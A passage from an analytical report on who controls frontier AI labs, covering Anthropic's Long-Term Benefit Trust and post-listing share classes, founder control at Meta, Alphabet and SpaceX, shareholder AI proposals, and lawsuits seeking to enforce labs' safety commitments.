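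Public shareholders would also find it easier to sue over the PBC duty to balance, because the $2 million threshold for listed companies would apply. A small group of investors who care about safety could meet that threshold, but so could a group who think the directors have given too little weight to profit.

The public might also learn more, because OpenAI might have to file some agreements it has so far kept private, including the contract that defines the SSC's approval right.

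## Control by a trust: Anthropic before and after its public listing

Anthropic relies on the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a small group of outsiders who can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. No charity sits above the company, and the trust has no valuable stake like the OpenAI Foundation's. Anthropic designed the trust with its own lawyers and academic advisers rather than in talks with attorneys general.

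When it introduced the trust in 2023, Anthropic argued that company law works badly when a business seriously harms people who have no dealings with it. Customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate their terms with a company, but the general public cannot. Only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, so directors have reason to put shareholders first, even in a public benefit corporation. Anthropic therefore created a shareholder that had the power to choose directors but no stake in the company's profits.

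### How the trust works

In an ordinary trust, the trustees hold property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust serves a stated aim instead, and its founding document normally determines who can enforce the trust. The LTBT has the same purpose as the one in Anthropic's charter, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees must use their powers to make sure the company balances its shareholders' financial interests with this purpose and with the interests of people its conduct affects.

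The trust exercises its powers through Class T stock, which only it holds. The stock pays nothing and carries no vote on general matters, but it lets the trust elect and remove certain directors.

The trust has five trustee positions, for people with no financial interest in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, and since then trustees have chosen their own successors. Existing trustees appoint a new one by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely.

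The trust gained its power over the board in stages. At first it could elect one of five directors, and the number was to rise to two and then three with time or as the company raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic phased in this power because it wanted a chance to correct mistakes in an experimental design and thought that young companies do better with simple governance. By February 2026, the charter gave the trust four of the board's seven seats.

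The company must also tell the trust in advance about certain actions that could significantly change its business. The examples that loops found in the charter in force before the listing include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. This right to notice does not let the trust veto those actions. An article by Theo Francis of the *Wall Street Journal*, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), describes the trust as able to block important decisions. That seems right mainly in an indirect sense, because the trustees can put people on the board who will block them.

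*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Anthropic expected the trustees to focus on rare, high-stakes questions, such as whether its leaders had good reasons to test future models for catastrophic risks rather than rush to market.

### Share classes and board seats after the listing

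Before the listing, Anthropic's founders had no special voting rights and owned less of the company than the founders of many technology firms. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, held about 2%, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. Selling shares to the public would have reduced the founders' influence further. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve a special class of shares that would give the founders control of most votes.

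Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading the next month after an offering at $83 each. The company now has five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
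| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The Class F share keeps its 50.1% however many shares Anthropic issues, so nobody can gain control by buying stock. The founders decide by majority how to vote it. If they cannot agree, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the Class A shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain at the company for 90 days. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which the Class F share lets them do without losing control.

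Class N separates money from votes in the opposite way. Zinner reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, before counting extra shares that the underwriters could buy. Neither company can vote that stock to elect directors. Class N shares generally convert to Class A when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, but those buyers would share the same 49.9%.

Class E is the most unusual of the five. Anthropic states on the prospectus cover only that Class E holders may vote on "certain limited matters," which Popular AI describes as specified protections. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. So at least some of the trust's choices can apparently go to a vote that includes employees. OpenAI's staff helped reverse a board decision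 in 2023 by threatening to leave. Class E gives Anthropic's employees a formal vote, which they can use without risking the company's survival, but it also makes the trust less independent of the people it oversees.

The trust elects a majority of the board, and the founders can decide the election of the other directors.

| Seats | Who elected them before the listing | Who elects them now | Directors in early October 2026 |
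| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | Common shareholders | All shareholders with a general vote, of which the founders hold 50.1% | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei |
| One | Preferred shareholders | The same general vote | Yasmin Razavi |
| Four | The trust | The trust, with a further approval required for one seat | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacancy |

A merger or a change to the mission in the charter would normally need approval from both the board and the shareholders. The trust's four directors can block either change on the board if they vote together, and the founders can do the same in the shareholder vote. Anthropic is therefore better protected against a sale or a change of mission than a company controlled by a single founder. Decisions to train or release a model are not subject to a comparable double check.

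Once the founders leave and the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of directors who serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article. This will make it harder for public shareholders to replace the directors they elect. It could also weaken the trust, unless the charter preserves the trust's power to dismiss these directors without cause.

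### Trustees and directors since 2023

The original trustees were:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization;
- Kanika Bahl, who ran Evidence Action, a global development charity;
- Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures US;
- Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026.

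By October 2026 only Shah remained. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, who had joined in June; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Kahn (2026) reported Stubbs's appointment in October in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The fifth position was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

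Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had joined the trust, but by October he was no longer a trustee. Some turnover is healthy in a body without term limits, but a trust that loses most of its members in about three years may struggle to build up knowledge of the company.

The trust has also been slow to fill one of its board seats. Jay Kreps, a technology executive, resigned from the board in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by October 7. This left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. So for more than four months the trust's appointees could not outvote the other directors, although the trust had the right to elect a majority. Loops urged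 the trust to fill the seat. The trustees may have been looking for the right person before the listing, but the trust's main power is to appoint directors, and it gave up some of that power by leaving the seat empty.

Most of the trust's known actions are appointments. It has also commented in the company's public benefit report, and Anthropic's safety policy gives it a say in outside reviews. It is not publicly known to have removed a director or stopped a release. Its influence may be hard to see, because directors who know that the trustees can dismiss them may avoid decisions the trustees would oppose. But the record is also consistent with the trust never having disagreed with management about anything important.

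### Replacing a director to stop a release

Suppose Anthropic's managers plan to release a model that the trustees think is unsafe, and one of the trust's own directors supports the release.

The trustees would have to learn of a planned launch in time to act. The known examples of actions that require notice involve transfers of a model or of shares, so a launch on Anthropic's own service might not require it. The trustees might still hear about the plan from a director or read about the dangers in one of the company's risk reports. If Anthropic wanted to go ahead partly on the ground that the model added little to existing risk, its safety policy would require the trust's approval, and the trustees could refuse. In other cases, they would have to work through the board.

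The trustees can remove the director only because that director holds one of the trust's four seats. If the release's main supporter were Dario Amodei, they could not remove him from the board. Removal would presumably require a majority of the trustees, as choosing a new trustee does, so with four in office, three would have to vote for it. They would not normally have to prove misconduct.

The trustees must then find a successor. One of the four seats requires a further approval, which could delay the replacement, and the founders and employees might try to overrule the trust's choice. The new director would also owe fiduciary duties to the company, so even if the trustees chose someone whose caution they trusted, that person would have to study the evidence and could not simply follow their orders.

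The new director's vote might be enough. Suppose that all three directors elected by shareholders support the release and that the trust's other directors oppose it:

| Board | Vote before the change | Vote after the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All seven seats filled | 4–3 for release | 4–3 against release |
| One of the trust's seats empty | 4–2 for release | 3–3 |

In the second case, if the tie-breaking rule survived the listing, the chief executive would decide. The trustees would also need to fill the empty seat.

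Managers could release the model before this process was finished, since there appears to be no explicit rule that release decisions must go to the board. The new majority could order a delay, and could dismiss the chief executive if he ignored it. It would then face some of the dangers that OpenAI's directors faced in 2023. Employees might side with the managers, and several of Anthropic's suppliers, including Google, are also shareholders. Zinner notes that suppliers have contractual rights over financing and unpaid rent, but that this does not show they have used those rights to pressure the company.

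The power to replace directors therefore works better for correcting a company's course over months than for stopping a release within days. To stop a release quickly, the trustees would need directors who already share their concern or a clear right to approve releases.

### Abolishing the trust

Published accounts give different figures for the vote needed to change or remove the trust, partly because Anthropic has changed the rules. In 2023 it expected most changes to have the trustees' agreement, but it also created "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rose as the trust gained power, because Anthropic expected to need to experiment less and to have more at stake.

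The figures of 75% and 85% come from this earlier period and may no longer apply. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, dates the final stage of the trust's phase-in to November 2024 and records that one year later there were two ways to amend the charter and change the trust. One involved the holders of 75% of the founders' voting common stock, and the other required 85% of the voting power.

In loops's reading, the charter in force by September 2026 gave other shareholders no way to override the trust, so any power to abolish it without its consent had to be in the unpublished trust agreement. The listing then introduced another charter, with the Class F and Class E shares. Mowshowitz's reading suggests that the founders and employees now have the main power to override the trust, but the exact thresholds are unclear.

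An investment fund that thought the trust's directors were too cautious might try to abolish the trust. Even if it persuaded every other holder of Class A shares to agree, they would have only 49.9% of the general vote and would lose if the founders voted the Class F share against them. Amazon and Google could not use their Class N stock to help.

The fund would therefore need the support of at least four of the seven founders, or a deadlock among them. In a deadlock, the Class F votes would divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so a majority of Class A would win.

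A shareholder vote alone would still not pass an ordinary charter amendment. The board must propose the amendment, and the trust elects most of the board. Those directors could decline, and the trustees could replace any who seemed likely to agree. Even if the board proposed the amendment, the trust could reject it in the separate vote of the Class T stock, all of which it holds.

The fund would need a route that doesn't require the trustees' consent, such as a failsafe in the trust agreement or in the terms of the Class T share. If Mowshowitz is right, this would take the support of the founders and the employees. If the old 85% threshold still existed and covered the general vote, the founders would need about 70% of the Class A votes in addition to their own 50.1%. If the employees' approval is enough instead, the founders could overrule the trust without the support of any outside investor.

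Abolishing the trust would not by itself end Anthropic's public benefit status. The prospectus allows for the end of Class T stock to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change." KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained that stock. But if the trust's four seats passed to the general vote, the founders could elect the whole board.

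The listing therefore made the trust much safer from outside investors, while leaving it more dependent on the founders' goodwill.

### Is the trust independent?

An early critical post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything they disliked. Public shareholders can no longer overrule, change or abolish it on their own. But the same argument now applies to the founders, because it is unclear whether the trust could survive a serious dispute with them if employees sided with them.

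The post also complained that the details were secret. In early October 2026 loops said the same of the trust agreement and the voting agreement, and argued that the public had an interest in knowing who controls such capable models. The voting agreement might, for example, require the trust to appoint particular people. Francis made a similar criticism of the trust's undisclosed terms on October 22, four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus.

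The filing answered part of this criticism by disclosing the new share structure and how the trust chooses its members. Anthropic also filed its charter, along with an amended version. Loops had thought the company might publish the two missing agreements during the listing, but it is unclear whether it has published the trust agreement. Anthropic declined to comment for the Reuters article on its governance. Its earlier explanations described the trust's main features and acknowledged that it was an experiment, which Anthropic was "not yet ready to hold [...] out as an example to emulate." The trust's experimental status is a fair reason to keep changing its design but a weaker reason to keep its rules private, since outsiders cannot judge an experiment without knowing its terms.

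Another criticism is that trustees choose their own successors, with no role for voters. Because Anthropic's board selected the first trustees, trustees may keep choosing people the company is comfortable with. Annual terms could make trustees more accountable, but only to their colleagues, who decide whether to reappoint them.

Letting trustees choose their successors is reasonable, because a trust could not protect the company from investors if investors chose its trustees, and could hardly oversee managers if managers did. Having elected officials choose them would create some political accountability but would also expose the trust to changes of government, and Anthropic's design does not include this. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, which at least removes the most obvious reason to favor profit over safety.

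The founders also have more influence over the trust than its formal independence suggests. The committee that receives notice of new trustees includes Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a founder. She can sit on it because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company," exempt from Nasdaq's usual requirement that independent directors handle nominations. Notice gives the company a chance to object before the trustees decide, though the committee cannot veto a trustee.

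Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic while they keep the Class F share, and the trust to take over once enough of them have left. Anthropic defends the founders' votes by saying the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." It can also point to the pressures of a public listing. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reported that the company was likely to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience as it burned through billions of dollars. Founder control could help it delay a profitable release during that period. But it provides no protection if the founders want to release a model too soon, which is when the trust would matter most.

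The trust also seems to have little expertise in AI safety, although Anthropic's prospectus lists that first among the kinds of expertise the company wants in trustees. The four trustees serving at the time of the listing were known mainly for work in global health, national security, economics and physics. Christiano, the best-known alignment researcher among the original five, had left. Mowshowitz calls the trust a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

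This is less of a problem if the trustees' job is to find good directors and let them judge the models. Shah and Bernanke have run large institutions, and Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security. The trustees can also ask for outside reviews of the company's risk reports. But in October the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. Both have managed risk, but neither is an AI safety specialist. If managers assured them that a dangerous model was safe, they and the trustees would depend heavily on outside reviewers or Anthropic's own staff to show that it wasn't.

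## Shareholder approval and founder control

Shareholders, not a trust or charity, choose all the directors at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX. Founders hold most of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each, rather than through one share with a fixed majority like Anthropic's Class F. Whether shareholder approval constrains these companies depends on which decisions need it and whether anyone but the founders can affect the result.

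### What shareholders vote on

Delaware law gives shareholders a vote on a short list of matters:

- the election of directors, usually every year;
- changes to the charter;
- most mergers;
- the sale, lease or exchange of all or substantially all of the company's assets;
- dissolving the company or moving it to another state.

Federal law also requires an advisory shareholder vote on executive pay, and stock exchange rules require shareholder votes on employee stock plans and some large share issues.

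Alphabet does not need shareholder approval to train or release a model. In June 2026, its board asked shareholders to elect ten directors, ratify the choice of auditor, add 200 million shares to the employee stock plan and endorse executive pay, according to the company's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Alphabet also needed no shareholder vote for its capital spending in 2025, which *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a financial data vendor, puts at $91.4 billion, up 74% in a year.

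The rule on selling assets comes closest to covering a model. A small lab that sold its only valuable model outright might be selling substantially all of its assets. But offering the same model to customers is ordinary business, and publishing the weights for free does not look like a sale, lease or exchange.

The rule is weaker still when the lab belongs to a larger company. Alphabet earned more than half of its 2025 revenue of $402.8 billion from search, so it could almost certainly sell Google DeepMind without its shareholders' approval.

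### The arithmetic of unequal votes

Suppose a company's founder owns 10 million Class B shares with ten votes each, and the public owns 100 million Class A shares with one vote each. Each side has 100 million votes, although the founder owns only about 9.1% of the company. Owning slightly more would give the founder a majority of the votes.

If each founder share carries 10 votes and every other share carries one, a founder who owns a fraction *x* of the shares can outvote all other shareholders combined when 10*x* > 1 − *x*, or *x* > 1/11. With *n* votes per founder share, the threshold is 1/(*n* + 1).

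Non-voting shares lower the threshold further. They make up 45% of Alphabet's stock, so someone could control the company by holding Class B shares equal to about 5% of all its stock.

| Company | Controlling holders | Share of votes | Share of stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% | About 13% |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 27.4% and 25.3% | Less than 11% together |
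| SpaceX | Elon Musk | About 86% | About 45% |

The Meta figures come from PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* and are consistent with the share counts in Meta's quarterly report. Alphabet's proxy statement gives its founders' votes, and PRI gives their ownership. The SpaceX figures combine the share counts for October 15, 2026 in SpaceX's quarterly report with the holdings in The Standard's *Musk discloses 484pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing*. They are accurate only if Musk's holdings had not changed since that August filing, and they leave out 350 million shares that he could acquire through options.

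Zuckerberg and Musk can each win any ordinary shareholder vote alone. At Alphabet, Page and Brin must vote together to be sure of winning. If they split, the other shareholders, who hold 47% of the votes, would decide the result.

Musk's share of the votes has grown since SpaceX's listing in June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026) estimated that he would hold 82.4% immediately after the offering. When other holders sell Class B shares, those shares generally convert to Class A and go from ten votes each to one, which increases the voting weight of the remaining Class B shares.

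SpaceX's charter also protects Musk regardless of the total vote. Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, as long as any Class B share exists. Only they can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive, so SpaceX's board cannot fire him the way OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023. Overseers of investment funds objected to this arrangement in a letter covered by Fortune (2026), noting that Musk can be fired only if he votes for his own removal.

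Under the rule, if Musk ever sold his Class B shares, the other Class B holders could elect most of the board, even though they own less than 1% of the company on the October figures.

### Shareholder proposals on AI

Shareholders can also put their own proposals on the ballot. Most are requests that the board may ignore even if they pass. The table gives the results of the AI proposals at Alphabet and Meta in 2026, with estimates of the results without insiders' votes.

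| Company | Request | Votes in favor | Estimate without insiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | Report on oversight of the data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet | Report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet | Add AI oversight to the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet | Report on water use in AI development | 1.5% | 4.6% |
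| Meta | Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta | Assess the data protection risks of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |

Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the official vote counts. *Meta AGM Results*, a post on a corporate governance blog, calculates the percentages and removes Zuckerberg's votes. The Alphabet estimates remove every Class B vote. Neither company publishes results by share class, so both methods assume that the insiders voted all these shares with the board.

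Assuming that all Class B votes were cast against a proposal can exaggerate outside support. A proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote won 31.1% of the vote, which becomes 95.9% if Class B votes are removed on that assumption. But people other than Page and Brin own about a tenth of the Class B shares. If all of them had backed the proposal, support among Class A holders would have been about 74%. That is still a large majority, and the founders' votes were enough to defeat the proposal.

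None of the AI proposals would have passed even without the insiders' votes, so founder control does not explain their defeat. Shareholders have also rejected AI proposals at Microsoft and Amazon, which have no ten-vote shares. At Microsoft's December 2024 meeting, a request for a report on how the company obtains its AI training data won a little over a third of the vote. This is close to the estimates for the data proposals at Alphabet and Meta, which suggests those estimates are realistic.

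Even a successful proposal would have had little effect on a model. Five of the six called for a report or assessment, and the other would have changed a committee's written duties. None called for the board to delay a release or hold a vote on one, partly because federal rules let companies exclude proposals about their ordinary business, which could easily include launching a particular model.

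*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits the audit committee proposal with getting the company to act before the vote. Alphabet's board set up a separate risk and compliance committee in October 2025, which met once that year, and cited it when asking shareholders to vote against the proposal. The timing is weak evidence that the proposal influenced the board.

### New limits on proposals

The SEC has made it easier for companies to keep shareholder proposals off the ballot. In February 2025 its staff said companies could more readily exclude a proposal whose subject was not significant to their own business. That November the staff stopped ruling on most disputes over exclusion for the season ending in September 2026. Companies could then exclude a proposal on their own judgment, and a shareholder who disagreed might have to sue.

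An older rule also works against shareholders at founder-controlled companies. Under thresholds the SEC adopted in 2020, a company can exclude a proposal that shareholders have voted on twice in five years if it won less than 15% of the vote the second time. Alphabet's training data proposal won 12.3% in 2025 and 12.2% in 2026. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* predicts that the proposal will return in 2027, but if those thresholds still apply, Alphabet can probably exclude it. The founders' votes count toward the total, so the proposal would have needed nearly half of the outside votes to reach 15%.

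Texas law allows much stricter limits on shareholder proposals than the federal rule, which has let a person with as little as $2,000 of stock, held for three years, submit one. SpaceX's bylaws use a 2025 Texas statute to require at least 3% of the voting shares, held for six months before the meeting and throughout it. SpaceX valued such a stake at about $53 billion at its offering price. The shareholder must also solicit holders of at least 67% of the voting power. The other shareholders together hold far less than that, so nobody can meet this requirement without soliciting Musk.

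The 3% requirement does not cover director nominations, but Musk's votes decide those elections anyway. SpaceX acknowledged in its prospectus that the rules may make proposals impracticable in some cases, and it expects someone to challenge the statute eventually. If the courts uphold it, Meta and Alphabet could adopt similar rules by moving to Texas, and their founders have enough votes to approve the move.

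### Microsoft's consent to OpenAI's restructuring

An investor without a majority can still have a veto if it bargained for one. Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, lists Microsoft among the parties that could have blocked OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to change the terms of their partnership.

Microsoft agreed to OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 and received a stake of about 27% in the new company, worth about $135 billion. The stake replaced Microsoft's existing claim on OpenAI's profits, so it was not simply a payment for consent. The two companies also rewrote their commercial terms.

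The new agreement changed who decides whether OpenAI has built AGI. OpenAI had previously said that its own board would decide, and declaring AGI would effectively have ended the partnership. According to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025), the new agreement required an independent panel of experts to verify any such declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first, and it would keep some commercial rights even after AGI.

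The panel makes it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI just to escape a contract. It also means that OpenAI's charity-controlled board can no longer cut off the company's largest partner on its own judgment, even if the board sincerely believes the technology has become too powerful to share.

Other investors had leverage through the terms of their funding. A right to withdraw money can work much like a veto when the company cannot afford to lose the money. Obsolete reported that OpenAI avoided having to repay $26.6 billion because investors accepted the restructuring in return for an end to the caps on their profits.

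An investor with a right to consent to a transaction has no duty to use that right for the public's benefit. When Microsoft and the two attorneys general held up the same transaction, the attorneys general negotiated safety powers for the nonprofit, while Microsoft negotiated shares and access to technology.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind tried to get similar protections from the opposite position. Google bought the London lab in 2014 and promised its founders an ethics board as part of the sale. Over the following years, the founders sought a more independent legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had proposed one like a nonprofit's, partly because they thought a single company should not control such powerful AI. Google refused, and DeepMind told its staff that spring that the talks were over. In 2023 Google merged the lab with Google Brain,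 its other main AI research group.

Once Google owned all of DeepMind's shares, it could choose the lab's directors, and DeepMind's leaders had no vote. Alphabet's public shareholders had no say in how Alphabet organized a subsidiary. The lab's researchers could threaten to leave, but that did not persuade Google to give up control.

The founders had much more bargaining power before the sale, when Google still needed their agreement. They might have asked for a special share with a veto over changes to the lab's structure, or for a contract that let an outside body enforce the promise of an ethics board. The promise alone left Google to decide what the board would do.

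### The merger of xAI into SpaceX

A merger normally needs approval at both companies, which is a useful check when they have different owners, because each side must be satisfied with the terms. Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI when SpaceX's acquisition of xAI took effect on February 2, 2026. Less than a year earlier, xAI had bought X Holdings, the owner of the social network X, in another deal between companies he controlled.

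Press reports at the time put the value of SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. xAI's investors received SpaceX shares, so a higher value for xAI relative to SpaceX gave them more of the combined company and SpaceX's existing investors less. Musk owned shares in both companies, so whether a higher value for xAI benefited him depended on how much of each he owned.

A separate vote by shareholders other than Musk could have tested whether the price was fair. It would have been a poor way to decide whether a rocket company should control a frontier lab, or to judge what would happen to xAI's safety practices, because investors in both companies could profit from a deal that was bad for the public. xAI had also already dropped its benefit corporation status, so it no longer had a public mission that could have impeded the deal.

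The merger also affected people who bought SpaceX shares later. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX had already committed more than three-quarters of the roughly $80 billion it expected from its public offering. Some of that money was to buy radio spectrum, and much of the rest was to repay debt held by the investment firm Valor Equity Partners, X Corp. and xAI investors.

Musk may face a more demanding vote if SpaceX combines with Tesla. In October 2026, independent board committees at the two companies were considering a merger but had not agreed on terms, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla-SpaceX Merger Vote Would Need 50% of Shares* (2026). Musk said that holders of 50% of all Tesla's shares would have to support the merger, so unvoted shares would count against it. Tesla has one vote per share and Musk does not own a majority, so its other shareholders could block the merger,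 which SpaceX's other shareholders could not do in an ordinary vote.

### Do shareholders speak for the public?

Anyone can buy a share in a listed company, and millions of people own shares through pensions and index funds. This would make a listed lab accountable to the public only if its shareholders resembled the public, wanted what the public wants and had enough votes to get it.

About six in ten American adults own some stock, according to Gallup, but the richest tenth of households own nearly nine-tenths of that stock by value, according to Federal Reserve data. Votes are counted per share, so a household with $1 million of Alphabet's Class A stock has a thousand times as many votes as one with $1,000.

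The 2026 results suggest that outside investors care more about their own rights than about AI oversight. At Meta, an estimated 85% of the votes other than Zuckerberg's supported ending the dual-class structure, compared with 33% for the report on AI data. Some investors may have opposed the AI proposals because they expected the reports to be useless, so the votes do not prove indifference to safety. But they give a board little reason to think its shareholders want the company to slow down.

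Investors also keep buying shares with weak voting rights. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with such structures have outperformed comparable stocks in their first three years, which gives investors a reason to accept weaker voting rights.

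Index funds are the best candidates to represent the public, because they invest for millions of savers and own small stakes in almost every large company. If one lab's model damaged the wider economy, an index fund would lose money on its other holdings. This gives it a reason to care about harms that an investor who owned shares only in that lab might ignore.

Fund managers cast most of their votes without asking the savers whose money they invest, and their duty is to protect those investments. They have no similar reason to prevent harms that barely affect share prices. A fund that owns shares in several competing labs may also gain from a rapid expansion of the whole industry. Fund managers have few votes at companies controlled by their founders. At Alphabet, BlackRock had 2.5% of the votes and Vanguard about 3.5%, based on filings from early 2024.

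Voters have some influence over some public pension funds. New York State's elected comptroller, for example, is the sole trustee of the state's main pension fund. Voters could remove a comptroller who ignored the dangers of AI, so the comptroller has some political accountability for how the fund votes its shares. But the comptroller must invest for the fund's members, and a fund with a small stake cannot outvote Zuckerberg or Musk.

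Equal voting rights would make founders more accountable to investors but would not necessarily make their labs safer. If every Meta share had one vote, outside shareholders could elect a board that would dismiss Zuckerberg for releasing a dangerous model, but they could also elect one that would dismiss him for withholding a profitable model.

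## Who can enforce a company's commitments in court

Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. If a plaintiff lacks standing, the judge dismisses the case without deciding whether the company broke its commitment. A court can therefore enforce a lab's written commitment only if someone with standing sues over it.

In federal court, plaintiffs must show that they have suffered or will soon suffer a concrete injury, that the defendant caused it, and that a court order would help. State courts set their own rules, and a statute may limit who can sue. Delaware's statute, for example, allows only certain shareholders to sue to enforce a company's public benefit duties.

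Matthew Platkin's recent work as a lawyer shows the difference standing makes. As New Jersey's attorney general, he helped lead a group of states that wrote to 13 AI companies in December 2025. They asked for safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings to consumers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General. An attorney general dissatisfied with a company's answer can often sue on the state's behalf. In private practice, Platkin needed a client with an injury. *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* (Redmond, 2026) reported that his firm sued OpenAI and Microsoft in March on behalf of a woman who said that long use of ChatGPT had caused her severe psychiatric harm.

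### Attorneys general

State attorneys general have the broadest standing, but they rarely use charity law to influence how a company is organized. A spokesman for Delaware's attorney general said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* that such intervention "does not happen often" and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals. Attorneys general more often use consumer protection law, which applies to every lab.

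California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI shows how state unfair competition law can make a voluntary promise enforceable. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies. Even if no law required OpenAI to make those assurances, California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits misleading the public.

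According to Xinhua, California wants court orders, restitution, any profits from the violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted one violation per defendant for each of the 80 incidents OpenAI admitted to, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could count many more violations, such as one for each person misled. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

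A claim of deception depends on a gap between what a company says and what it does, so a lab can avoid such a claim by openly weakening a promise before departing from it.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026. PPC Land (2026) counted ten claims, including deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight other states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They also want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values.

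These requests would affect how models are trained, which company law leaves almost entirely to managers. But attorneys general choose their own cases, and a citizen who thinks a lab has broken a commitment generally cannot force them to sue.

### Shareholders

Shareholders who accuse directors of breaching their duties usually have to sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. They must also show that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue. This route works better for disputes over a sale of control than for disputes over an AI model, because courts examine directors' conflicts of interest more closely than their judgments about technology.

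If a listed lab makes false statements about its safety practices and its share price falls when the truth comes out, investors who bought shares in the meantime can also sue for their losses under federal securities law. Anthropic's listing therefore created a large new group of people who might be able to enforce its safety statements. However, courts often dismiss claims based on vague statements, such as a commitment to responsible development, and investors have no loss to recover if a dangerous release raises the share price.

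### Musk's suit against OpenAI

Donors usually cannot sue a charity for straying from its purpose, because they have given the money away and the law leaves enforcement mainly to the attorney general. A donor who gave money on specific terms has a better argument. Elon Musk claimed to be such a donor.

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), or about $44 million, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. He sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case, and sued again in federal court in August. The second suit originally included many other claims, but two remained against OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman at the end of the trial:

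- **Breach of charitable trust:** Musk had given the money for a nonprofit mission, and the defendants abandoned that mission by building a for-profit business.
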